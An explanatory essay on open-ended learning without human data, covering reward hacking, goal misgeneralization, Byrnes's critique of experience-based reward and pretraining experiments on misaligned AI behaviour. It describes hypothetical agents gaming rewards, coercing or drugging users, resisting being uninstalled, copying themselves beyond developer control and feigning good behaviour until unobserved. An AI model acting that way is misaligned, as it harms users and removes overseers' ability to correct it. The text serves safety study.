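# Open-ended learning without curated data and control over which goals emerge

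## What open-ended learning is and which human choices remain in it

Open-ended learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system keeps producing behaviours or artifacts that an observer finds new and can still learn from. The idea grew out of artificial life, the study of simulated worlds in which programs or creatures reproduce, vary and compete. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to game-playing programs that train against copies of themselves, simulated robots that practise on computer-generated terrain, and language models that write their own exercises. In all of these, the learner generates much of its own experience, so people write or choose less of it.

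Developers influence a chatbot's values partly by choosing the human text it learns from. Without that text, this influence shrinks or disappears, and developers may also lose control over the system's goals. A goal here means whatever a trained system's behaviour consistently aims at, including in situations unlike its training. A value is a broad, lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Human decisions can still strongly shape a system that learns without human data, and it helps to identify those decisions before asking what happens without them.

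### How each kind of training works

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to the next fragment of text. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the network on an enormous body of human writing until it gives high probability to what people wrote. In curated pretraining, developers filter, weight or supplement that text. For example, they might remove the nastier forums to make the model less abusive. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. People write sample answers for it to imitate and rate the answers it generates, and further training shifts it toward the answers they prefer.

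Reinforcement learning replaces the example to imitate with a number. An agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, usually computed by a rule the designer wrote. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely, so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, might earn a point for each gram of dirt it picks up. Nobody shows it how to clean; it tries things, and training reinforces whatever scores.

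In self-play, a system's opponents or partners are copies or earlier versions of itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from a random network and played both sides of every training game, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because the opponent improves as fast as the learner, the difficulty stays matched to the learner's skill without anyone adjusting it.

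A self-generated curriculum extends this from opponents to tasks. The learning system makes the sequence of problems or environments it trains on. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D game world built at DeepMind, where a generator kept changing the games and maps based on how well the agents were doing.

Artificial life can work without a numerical reward. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the biologist Thomas Ray describes his world Tierra, where self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory. Mutation produces new variants, and programs that copy themselves well become common.

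### Novelty that an observer can learn from

What would make any of these systems open-ended, as opposed to merely long-running? Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, answer with two conditions, both relative to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which could be game strategies, scientific papers or aircraft designs. Having seen the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts a later artifact $X_T$ and makes an error $\ell(t,T)$. The sequence is novel if

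$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The sequence is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who has watched for longer predicts the same artifact better. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

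Their example is a research student reading another laboratory's papers. The later papers would astonish a student who stopped reading years ago, but each one makes more sense to someone who has read its predecessors. Random noise on a screen fails on novelty, because once the observer has learned the distribution of the dots, frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 100. If somebody keeps switching the screen to an arbitrary new kind of noise, each switch brings a surprise, but the noise fails on learnability because earlier kinds give no clue to the next.

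A simple example is a counter that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each toss of a fair coin. The best guess for any later position is the current position, and the expected squared error of that guess is the number of steps in between, $T-t$. An observer who stops watching at step 10 has an expected error of 2 for step 12 and 10 for step 20, and the error keeps growing for later steps. Watching until step 15 reduces the error for step 20 from 10 to 5. Both conditions hold, so the counter is open-ended by the formulas. This is a weakness of the definition, which was surely not meant to include such a process.

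Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, press a related complaint: an agent can go on generating novel and learnable behaviour without ever getting better at anything. They begin from reward instead. For each level of expected reward $\rho$, they ask how much an agent must know about its environment to choose actions that good:

$$B_\rho=\inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A).$$

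Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, $\bar r_\theta(A)$ for the average reward of action $A$, and $I$ for the information the action carries about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make this quantity, averaged over its history, grow in proportion to time. An environment with a fixed set of $n$ actions never qualifies, because identifying one of them takes at most $\log n$ units of information. The paper's positive example has infinitely many switches of unknown value, most of them harmful, so there is always another good one to find.

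Neither of the rival definitions concerns goals, and for the question of control this matters more than the dispute between them. Zhu and Van Roy assume a fixed reward function. The first example that Hughes and colleagues give of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, whose strategies kept surprising experts while its objective, winning at Go, never changed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) adopts the definition by Hughes and colleagues but claims that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective, so that alignment cannot mean matching a system to a given reward. That describes Tierra fairly well, but AlphaGo is a counterexample. A system's behaviour can keep changing indefinitely while it pursues one goal, so showing that the goal itself drifts requires separate evidence.

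Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs is novel but incomprehensible to a mouse, while an engineering student can learn from it. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, a successor to the XLand agents, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training because its task space and network size are limited. They do not consider language models trained on a fixed dataset open-ended, at least for an observer able to model that dataset.

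### Setting the rules of a system without specifying its product

"The goal" of an AI system can mean at least three things, which *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) names separately. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not hurting anybody. The explicit incentives are what the search process rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agent pursues.

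Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, results from a mismatch between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. The system scores well on the stated reward in a way the designer did not want. One example is a robot vacuum, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt repeatedly. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the reward may be good, and the mismatch is between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. The system learns a goal that matched the reward during training but differs from it in new situations. For example, a vacuum trained only in homes where the dirt lay on rugs might learn to head for rugs, and no one watching the training would notice the difference. In a house with clean rugs and a filthy kitchen, it would then go to the rugs instead of the dirt.

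In the standard biological example, natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, but humans evolved hunger, sexual desire and other proxies that served those ends in the ancestral environment. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

In ordinary, directed training, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. A developer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that in open-ended search, the incentive is more like a hypothesis about which creative pressures will eventually lead to good results. A researcher hoping for intelligence might reward organisms for surviving rather than for being intelligent. The designer, like the regulator of an economy or the head of a research fund, sets rules and conditions from which products emerge that nobody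 specified. These products also depend on co-evolution and accidents of history, so small changes at the start may have effects no one can foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues also leave open the possibility that higher-level regularities lead many different runs to similar results. Which of these happens is an empirical question, and how much designers can control the results depends mostly on the answer.

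They also argue, in tension with the rest of the safety literature, that a gap between explicit and agent incentives can be a good thing, because nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from people having outgrown the incentives that produced them. That may be right, but the people making this judgment are themselves products of evolution, and a designer who had wanted organisms devoted to reproduction would have to call the human case a failure of control.

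Sometimes a language model writes the explicit incentives as well. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) discusses Eureka, a method that uses one to write reward functions for simulated robots. Across 29 environments, the generated rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of tasks. According to the survey, reward hacking becomes harder to deal with here because no human specified the objective. The designer still has an ideal objective, but now has to look for the error in a rule they didn't write.

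### What "without human data" can mean

The phrase can mean that the system learned from no human text, that nobody demonstrated the task or rated the system's attempts, or that nobody chose the tasks. These three claims are logically independent.

AlphaZero learned without text or demonstrations, but people chose its tasks, which were to win at chess, shogi or Go. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the reverse, a language model that sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. The paper places this method at the end of a progression. Imitation learning needs questions, reasoning and answers written by humans or machines. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers does not need the reasoning, but it still uses questions chosen by experts. Absolute Zero does not need those questions either. It starts from a single trivial program that returns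 its own input, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have done without even that. Only the tasks are free of human data, however, because the method was applied to existing base models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, that had already been pretrained on human text.

Language-model systems tend to be "free of human data" only in this limited way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that models should generate their own problems to get past the limits of human data, but it is about models already pretrained on human data. Hughes and colleagues count this pretraining as an advantage, because earlier open-ended searches struggled to produce anything people found interesting, and a model trained on human writing has picked up some sense of what people find interesting. If models also absorb human values from human text, which is contested, then such a system has some of those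 values before it starts generating its own problems.

### The levers that remain

A lever is a choice by developers that changes a system's goals. Data is only one of six. Another is reward, where somebody writes the rule that scores behaviour or chooses the program that will write it. The environment, which includes the physics, the available actions and the other agents, determines what can happen. The curriculum determines which tasks come up and in what order. Selection comes later, when developers keep what they like from the search's results and perhaps use it to produce more. Post-training trains a finished system further toward something its developers want.

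These choices can overlap. XLand's designers wrote a short vocabulary of physical relations (being near, being on, seeing, holding, and their negations) that apply to players, objects and floors. Every goal in XLand is a logical combination of these relations. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is "I see my opponent" and the other's is "my opponent does not see me". The generator can assemble a vast number of games nobody thought of, but no XLand reward can depend on anything outside that vocabulary.

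| System | Human text | Demonstrations or ratings | Source of the tasks | Other human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical chat model | Yes, in bulk | Yes, usually both | Mostly people | Filtering of the text, rules for raters, order of the training stages |
| AlphaZero | None | None | People: win at chess, shogi or Go | Full rules of each game, the score for win, draw and loss, a network shaped to the board, a cap on game length |
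| XLand agents | None | None | A generator working from human-written relations | Physics, shapes and gadgets, the reward rule, the measure of progress |
| Absolute Zero | Yes, inside the base model | None added | The model, within three human-chosen task types | Prompts, the Python program that checks answers, the reward rules, a list of forbidden software packages |
| Tierra | None | None | No tasks; programs persist or vanish | The ancestor program, the allocation of processor time, the rule for removing programs |

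The last column is never empty, even for Tierra, the extreme case, which has more design in it than its reputation suggests. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined little beyond the "physics and chemistry" of the computer. The same article lists a hand-written ancestor of 80 instructions, a "time slicer" that hands out computing time evenly, and a "reaper" that removes the oldest programs or those that make the most errors. Ray therefore built in a selection pressure against error-prone programs, but no human chooses what the survivors do with their computing time.

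### Strong levers and precise levers

Having many levers doesn't help a developer if none of them has the expected effect, so their strength and precision matter too. A lever is strong if moving it changes the system's goals a lot, and precise if the change consistently matches the developer's prediction across runs.

Let $g$ measure how far a system's behaviour aims at some goal in situations unlike its training. Suppose a developer trains the system several times with a lever at setting $a$, varying only the random seed, and finds that $g$ has average $\bar g_a$ and spread $\sigma_a$ across the runs. Repeating this at setting $b$ gives $\bar g_b$ and $\sigma_b$. The lever's strength is the difference $|\bar g_a-\bar g_b|$. The lever is precise if $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are small and the averages are close to the developer's forecast. A lever can be precise but weak, moving every run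 by the same small amount, but one that is strong and imprecise is more worrying.

Ecoffet and colleagues collect several examples of both kinds from breeding and ecology. Breeders who wanted tame foxes got them in only 30 generations, which suggests that selective breeding was a strong and fairly precise lever. An attempt to raise honey production produced "killer bees". People released cane toads in Australia to solve a particular problem, but the toads had no effect on it and did great damage elsewhere. A lever's strength therefore depends on the outcome being considered, and a lever that barely affects its target may still have large effects on other things. The fox and toad results may differ because people chose which foxes to breed in each generation, whereas the release of the toads was a single intervention in a system that then ran without supervision.

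Ecoffet and colleagues also propose measuring precision directly by running an open-ended search for a while, splitting it into copies with the same history but different random seeds, and seeing how far apart the copies end up. If they scatter, no setting chosen at the start determined the result, even if it had a dramatic effect in one of the copies. They also suggest testing many combinations of selection pressures to find ones that steer the search reliably. Such experiments are affordable in small simulated worlds, but pretraining a large language model ten times to see how much the seed matters costs ten times as much as doing it once. With only one run per setting, a researcher cannot tell whether the setting or the seed produced the result.

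## The argument that human data carries human values, and the case for reward instead

Human text is the means of shaping goals that a system learning from its own experience most obviously lacks. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align reinforcement-learning agents, argues that nobody yet has a replacement for it. His *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) responds to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a book chapter by David Silver, whose work led to AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly from experience. Byrnes expects that too, but he disputes that Silver and Sutton know, even in outline, how to make such agents do what people want.

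### How pretraining turns observation into conduct

The argument starts from an oddity of pretraining. When the next letter in a document is "a", training makes the network likelier to output "a" in that context. Written out, training adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the next fragment of text and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. To get the model to write, a developer then samples from the same $p_\phi$. The prediction and the action are one object. A network that has learned that people usually answer a polite question politely will, for that reason alone, answer politely.

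Brains have no simple way to turn predictions into actions like this. While someone listens to a friend talk, her brain predicts sounds, but to talk herself she has to send commands to her mouth. Sutton makes nearly the same point in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He says a teacher can tell a pupil that the capital of France is Paris, but no one can tell the pupil which muscles to move to pronounce it. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes thinks they do it because they want to, which is why a teenager takes up skateboarding when someone he admires does it and loses interest when someone he despises does.

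In Byrnes's example, an agent without this automatic imitation watches a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. It learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes and that nobody minds his queuing. These facts give the agent a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream, and no reason to be glad that Ahmed got some. Learning more about Ahmed's feelings doesn't help, because an agent can understand them without caring about them, just as a hunter reasons about what the deer can see and hear. Most people do pick up a little sense of how they ought to behave from watching others, but Byrnes attributes this to an inborn drive to fit in and be liked, which more than 95% of people have and which an artificial agent has only if somebody builds it in.

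If an agent learns only from consequences, and facts about people don't make it care about them, then any concern for people has to come from its reward function. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that produces such concern, and Byrnes, who works on the problem full-time, says he has no good plan. He therefore expects a powerful agent of this kind to cooperate while cooperation benefits it and to act against people when it no longer does. If the agent seemed kind, he would be almost certain that it was pretending.

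This argument is about algorithms and has very little experimental support of its own. For the claim that knowledge of feelings doesn't create concern, Byrnes cites attempts to teach empathy to sociopaths, which seem mostly to have taught them to fake it. His source is *The Psychopath Test*, a popular book by the journalist Jon Ronson, so this is better taken as an illustration. The claim about pretraining is better supported, since the formula shows the mechanism. But it applies to human conduct in general, so the same mechanism can pass on bad behaviour as easily as good. Byrnes takes the apparent niceness of chat models as mildly encouraging evidence about those models only. He also noted in 2025 that a small but growing share of their ability came from reinforcement learning, and that sociopathic behaviour was growing along with it.

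On this account, an agent could read every book ever written without inheriting anyone's values, as long as it read them as observations. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that their agents should be exposed to human culture and learn from it as part of their experience. That would give the agents a great deal of human data. If Byrnes is right, they would learn from it what people value without coming to value it themselves, because they would not be trained to imitate it.

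### Silver and Sutton's reward proposal

Silver and Sutton want to do without imitation because a system that copies people has trouble getting past what people know. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echolocation, like a bat. To train one on prepared data, a company would need an expert who already knew what the right data looked like. A drone that learned from its own flights could manage without that expert. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a success and a warning. They improved enormously by learning from the internet, but the internet is finite and far smaller than the world.

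An agent that doesn't learn from human examples needs a reward to learn from. In the chapter that Byrnes quotes at length, Silver and Sutton note that the world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, exam results, heart rates, profits, crop yields and energy consumption. A designer could pick one and train an agent to maximise it. They suggest that even a single signal might produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can take many skills. But they recognise that users couldn't steer such an agent. An agent trained only to maximise crop yields, for example, wouldn't be useful to someone who wants to learn Spanish.

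Their answer is a reward that changes with the user. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the environment, and outputs a single number, the reward. When a user asks to get fitter, the network might build the reward out of heart rate, sleep and steps. When the user asks for help with Spanish, it might use exam results. The user also reports now and then how satisfied he is, and these reports adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, which one can write as

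$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\pi_w)\big],\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r_w(x_t)\Big].$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measured signals at step $t$, $r_w$ is the reward network with adjustable settings $w$, $\pi_w$ is the behaviour that earns the most reward from $r_w$, and $F$ is the user's feedback on that behaviour. The lower level does nearly all the learning and needs no human input. The upper level needs only a little, and the authors hope that a small amount of human data will be enough to direct a large amount of autonomous learning. They are giving up data as a lever and relying on reward instead.

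### "Improve my fitness", worked through

Silver and Sutton give no formula for the fitness reward, so suppose the network settles on this one for each day:

$$r=\frac{\text{steps}}{10{,}000}+\frac{\text{hours asleep}}{8}-\frac{\text{resting heart rate}}{60}.$$

A sedentary user takes 4,000 steps, sleeps six hours and has a resting heart rate of 75. The reward is 0.4 + 0.75 − 1.25, or −0.1. The agent suggests walking to work, finds the user a running partner and dims the lights at ten. A few months later the user takes 9,000 steps, sleeps 7.2 hours and has a heart rate of 66, and the reward is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.1, or 0.7. The reward rose because the user got fitter, which is the intended case. For a weak agent with few options, it may well be the usual one.

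Byrnes suggests that an agent with more options could take the step tracker off the user's wrist and attach it to a paint shaker. If the shaker registers two steps a second, the tracker counts 172,800 in a day, and the first term alone is worth 17.28 even if the user takes no steps. The developer might respond by capping the count at 10,000. That removes the incentive to run the shaker all night, but the shaker still reaches 10,000 more reliably than a person who is tired or facing bad weather.

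Better sensors would deal with the shaker, but not with Byrnes's other cases, in which the agent forces the user to exercise on pain of death or drugs him to sleep. The steps in those cases are real and the sleep is at least measurable, but the formula leaves out whether the user agreed to any of it. The agent also has a reason to stay switched on. At 0.7 points a day, and with little discounting of the future, it would lose nearly 1,300 points over five years if the user uninstalled it tomorrow. Long projects make this worse. An agent told to help someone learn Spanish over five years could do better with more money, whatever the source, and could spend some of it on bribing the examiner.

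All of that is specification gaming. Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right. Agents of the kind Byrnes has in mind contain a second learned component, the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. They need it because they have to judge a plan before carrying it out, when there is no reward yet to go by. A common way to train it is to nudge the estimate after each step:

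$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\big],$$

where $s$ is the situation, $s'$ the one that followed, $r$ the reward received in between and $\alpha$ a small step size. The estimates become good for situations the agent has been in. Everywhere else they are extrapolations.

Byrnes's fitness example can be taken further than he takes it. Suppose the developers somehow get a perfect reward, which tracks the user's health as a wise doctor would judge it. During training, users who followed the agent's advice got healthier and users who ignored it didn't, so the value function learned to assign a high value to users doing what the agent says. Then a cardiologist forbids one user to run. The agent has never met this situation, and its value function assigns a high value to a plan to talk him out of following the doctor's advice. He runs and collapses. The reward then drops, and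 the update lowers the value assigned to similar plans in future.

For many mistakes, it is good enough to correct the AI afterward so that it does better next time. Byrnes worries about plans that leave no next time, such as the AI copying itself to a computer outside the developers' control or rewriting its own reward function, because the correction comes only after the plan has worked.

His favourite illustration of the gap between reward and value is that many people refuse to try an addictive drug precisely because it would be very rewarding. Some go further and change the reward itself. An alcoholic, for example, may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. This seems sensible to the person doing it, but a programmer who had written that person's reward function, and expected it to determine what the person pursued, would see the person tampering with it.

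### Adjusting the reward from user feedback

Silver and Sutton could fairly object that they propose a reward that adapts, not a fixed formula. On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver discussed the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He said that a system that aimed at human well-being and could read people's distress would notice that the paperclips were upsetting them and shift to a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

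Byrnes finds the written description vague and guesses that it means something like two big buttons on the wall, marked "good" and "bad". A small learning system inside the reward function uses the button presses to choose weights on, say, 100 measured quantities. He calls the space of possible weights "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every setting gives a reward that leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, a clever method for choosing among them doesn't help.

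The word "every" is the weakest part of Byrnes's claim. He supports it with a handful of examples and an offer to break any reward function someone writes down. The offer is a good one, and nobody he discusses has responded with a reward function that survives. But his guess is narrower than what Silver and Sutton wrote. Their network takes the agent's interactions with the user as input, and a large network with that input could represent something like "don't coerce the user", which no weighting of step counts can, so the space might contain a good reward function.

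Finding it is harder, because the search relies on user feedback, which reflects only what the user notices. A user who is being forced onto a treadmill will press "bad" if he is able to, but a user whose tracker is on the paint shaker sees excellent numbers and presses "good". The agent can also influence the feedback. Byrnes points out that a system that scores itself by people's signals of happiness and distress can gain by pressuring or altering the people. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that human feedback might be treated as the agent's single overall objective. The same difficulty applies there, and the agent would be optimizing the feedback directly. The two-level scheme would probably do well at catching faults that annoy users, but it has no special way of catching faults that please them.

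### The human brain's reward function

Human development suggests that reward can lead to concern for others. A baby is born with a reward function in which pain is bad and food is good when it is hungry, and it learns from experience under that function. Nobody programs other people's behaviour into it. Yet most babies grow into adults who care about someone other than themselves, and evolution produced this arrangement without aiming for it.

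Byrnes accepts all of this, and it is why he thinks a solution probably exists. Something in the human reward function must make kindness and belonging feel good in themselves, and researchers might be able to copy it if they understood it, which they don't yet. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on facts about the world outside the agent, such as heart rates and exam results. Byrnes suspects that the human social reward is different in kind and depends partly on what the brain is thinking, as if a probe in the planning system fed into the reward. A reward like that could in principle respond to a plan to deceive someone before the plan produced any visible behaviour, which a reward based on step counts could not do. This is still a conjecture, and Byrnes says that this part of the brain is poorly understood.

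So the human case shows only that reward can produce concern for others, which Byrnes doesn't deny. It is also limited reassurance, because people have rarely had to rely on the kindness of someone vastly more capable than everyone else combined. The few per cent of people who lack the social drives grow up among the same relatives and neighbours as everybody else, which fits Byrnes's view that the drives matter more than the examples, although the two groups may differ in other ways too.

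Two of Byrnes's arguments are in tension, however. He argues that an agent which gains by cooperating in 95% of situations won't cooperate in the other 5%, since it has learned only that cooperation is usually to its advantage. He also argues that an agent can learn to value something other than what its reward function favours, as with the person who refuses the drug. If so, years of rewarded cooperation might leave an agent that values cooperation for its own sake. Byrnes could answer that the person refusing the drug is still serving other inborn drives, such as the wish to be respected, and that an agent without such drives has nothing else to come to value. He does consider whether errors in the reward and errors in the learned values might cancel out, but he thinks this unlikely, since nothing causes them to.

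That seems right, but a lack of reasons to expect a good outcome doesn't make a particular bad one nearly certain, and an analogy with sociopaths is weak support for "all but certain." The argument better supports the claim that reward is an imprecise way to shape an agent's goals, with effects nobody can yet forecast, than the claim that it reliably produces callousness. That unpredictability is reason enough for concern when a developer is about to give such an agent a great deal of power.

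### Whether ordinary engineering would fix it

Another reply is that developers will have to solve much of this anyway, because a coding agent that cheats on its tests is a bad product. One commenter under Byrnes's post leaned toward thinking that nobody can reach extreme capabilities without largely solving reward hacking, and that the tools used to solve it would then be available for safety too. The commenter cited OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two models from early 2025, as evidence.

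Byrnes mostly agreed about systems like those. He replied that if training can teach a model that correct answers are good, it can also teach the model that flagrant lying is bad, because developers can detect both. He expected the companies to correct o3's dishonesty soon and without new ideas. His argument depends on the lying being flagrant. Commercial pressure removes cheating that customers and developers can see, but it does much less about cheating that passes for good work. A model that cheats only where no one is looking may sell better than one that never cheats.

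More generally, developers correct faults by what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train the agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch the agent off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent learned to collect points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. A designer who sees that can put rewards along the course. This loop is why reinforcement learning works as well as it does despite the problems above, and Byrnes expects it to keep working for quite a while.

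He thinks it fails when agents become good enough at planning. Just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to switch it off when they dislike its plans can treat them as an obstacle to prepare for, most simply by behaving well until it no longer has to. This requires that the agent's goals are already wrong, that it understands how its developers would react, and that it has some way to get around them. Developers could stop this by reliably preventing any one of these conditions.

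Byrnes expects the change to come rather sharply. If it came gradually, agents would at first try to hide things and do it badly, and developers could learn from catching them. Byrnes anticipates this in a footnote, where he predicts that developers would run the debugging loop until the warning signs stopped appearing, and everyone would congratulate one another. The prediction is cynical, but the loop as he describes it does select for agents whose faults don't show. A developer could instead use a warning sign to find out why the agent was hiding something. That takes longer than retraining the agent until the sign goes away, and it requires some way of telling whether the cause has gone too.

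Shortening the agent's horizon might help. An agent rewarded for improving someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to make a five-year plan to amass money. MONA, a technique from DeepMind researchers, takes a similar approach. Its developers treat effective strategies that people can't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton see them as one of the main attractions of learning from experience. Byrnes, unusually, sides with Silver and Sutton on capability. He thinks MONA is too limiting and that powerful general agents will probably need long-term goals, though he doesn't think this is good news.

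### The companies building such learners

The chapter's two authors now run companies built on its central idea. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe, and that it intends to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its hires since then include Wojciech Czarnecki, who studied teams of agents that learn to cooperate and compete, and Junhyuk Oh, who did early work in 2025 on getting AI to invent reinforcement-learning methods. Kahn takes Oh's hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its own research. If so, people there may choose less of the learning method as well as less of the data.

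Someone at Ineffable still has to decide what the reward is, and the public descriptions give few details about it. When Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, announced its investment, it praised agents that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data and discover knowledge for themselves. The announcement contains nothing about safety or how anyone will set the agents' goals. Before the company existed, Silver endorsed the view that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and made remarks about distress signals that show he had thought about the problem. Byrnes challenged him to publish the reward function in pseudocode so that others could try to break it.

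Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, games programmer John Carmack's AI company. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, their distant goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* describes agents that would handle variation, evaluation and selection by themselves. *The Oak Architecture*, a talk Sutton gave in 2025, outlines a design in which the agent also sets its own subtasks. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, poses a task based on that feature, learns to solve it and then plans with what it has learned.

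Sutton worries less about safety than Silver does. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked why people were already afraid of AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that Sutton himself reasons at length about such agents in his chapter, and is right to. When an interviewer for Sequoia Capital asked whether success at Oak would make humans irrelevant, Sutton said he didn't think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them.

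The interview has more bearing on control when the founders discuss synthetic data. Javed complained that when companies train on it, humans have to decide which data is good, and he called this a bottleneck. That decision does limit capability, but it also gives people a way to influence what the system comes to value, and Oak's purpose is to remove it. Neither founder objects to pretraining as such, and Javed said that developers could do as much of it as they liked provided the system went on learning afterwards. An Oak agent might therefore start out with habits imitated from people. Neither Javed nor Byrnes can settle by argument whether those habits would survive years of learning from reward.

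Continual learning also makes testing harder. Companies that sell language models can test a model and then freeze it, so the public uses the same weights that were tested. Oak's agents would keep changing after release, and Javed expects copies of one agent to learn different things from their different experiences. The spread between runs that makes a lever imprecise would then appear among products already in use. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* adds that Oak's methods learn from each moment without storing or replaying data. A developer who finds harmful behavior in a pretrained model can search the text it learned from. With an Oak agent, there would be nothing to search unless someone had kept a separate record.

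## Experiments that change the pretraining data and measure the values

Byrnes argues that language models learn how to behave by imitating what people write. If so, changing the text they are trained on should change their behavior. A proper test requires pretraining several models that are identical except for the text being tested. This is expensive and few groups have done it, but studies published in 2026 give a rough idea of how much the data affects behavior.

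### Models that differ only in what they read about AI

The web contains many stories about treacherous machines, and a model told to act as an AI assistant might behave like the AIs described in its training data. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. The paper uses "misaligned behaviour" to mean things like deceiving developers, seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

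The researchers trained each model on about 500 billion tokens (fragments of words) of web text, then on another 50 billion in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses longer and better documents. One model got the web text unchanged. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds, roughly 9% of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other text. Two more got the unchanged web text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other language models had written as news stories, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. These documents showed AIs in high-stakes situations choosing the misaligned action for one model and the aligned action for the other, often after considering the misaligned one.

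Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 two-choice questions from published material on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The score is the share of misaligned answers, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question. For the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, the researchers had generated training documents about similar scenarios, around 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks, so the answers to those show whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents don't cover.

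All the models then went through the same two steps of post-training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, which trains the model to imitate sample answers. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The last column below gives scores after both steps, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

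| Text about AI | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned AIs added at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

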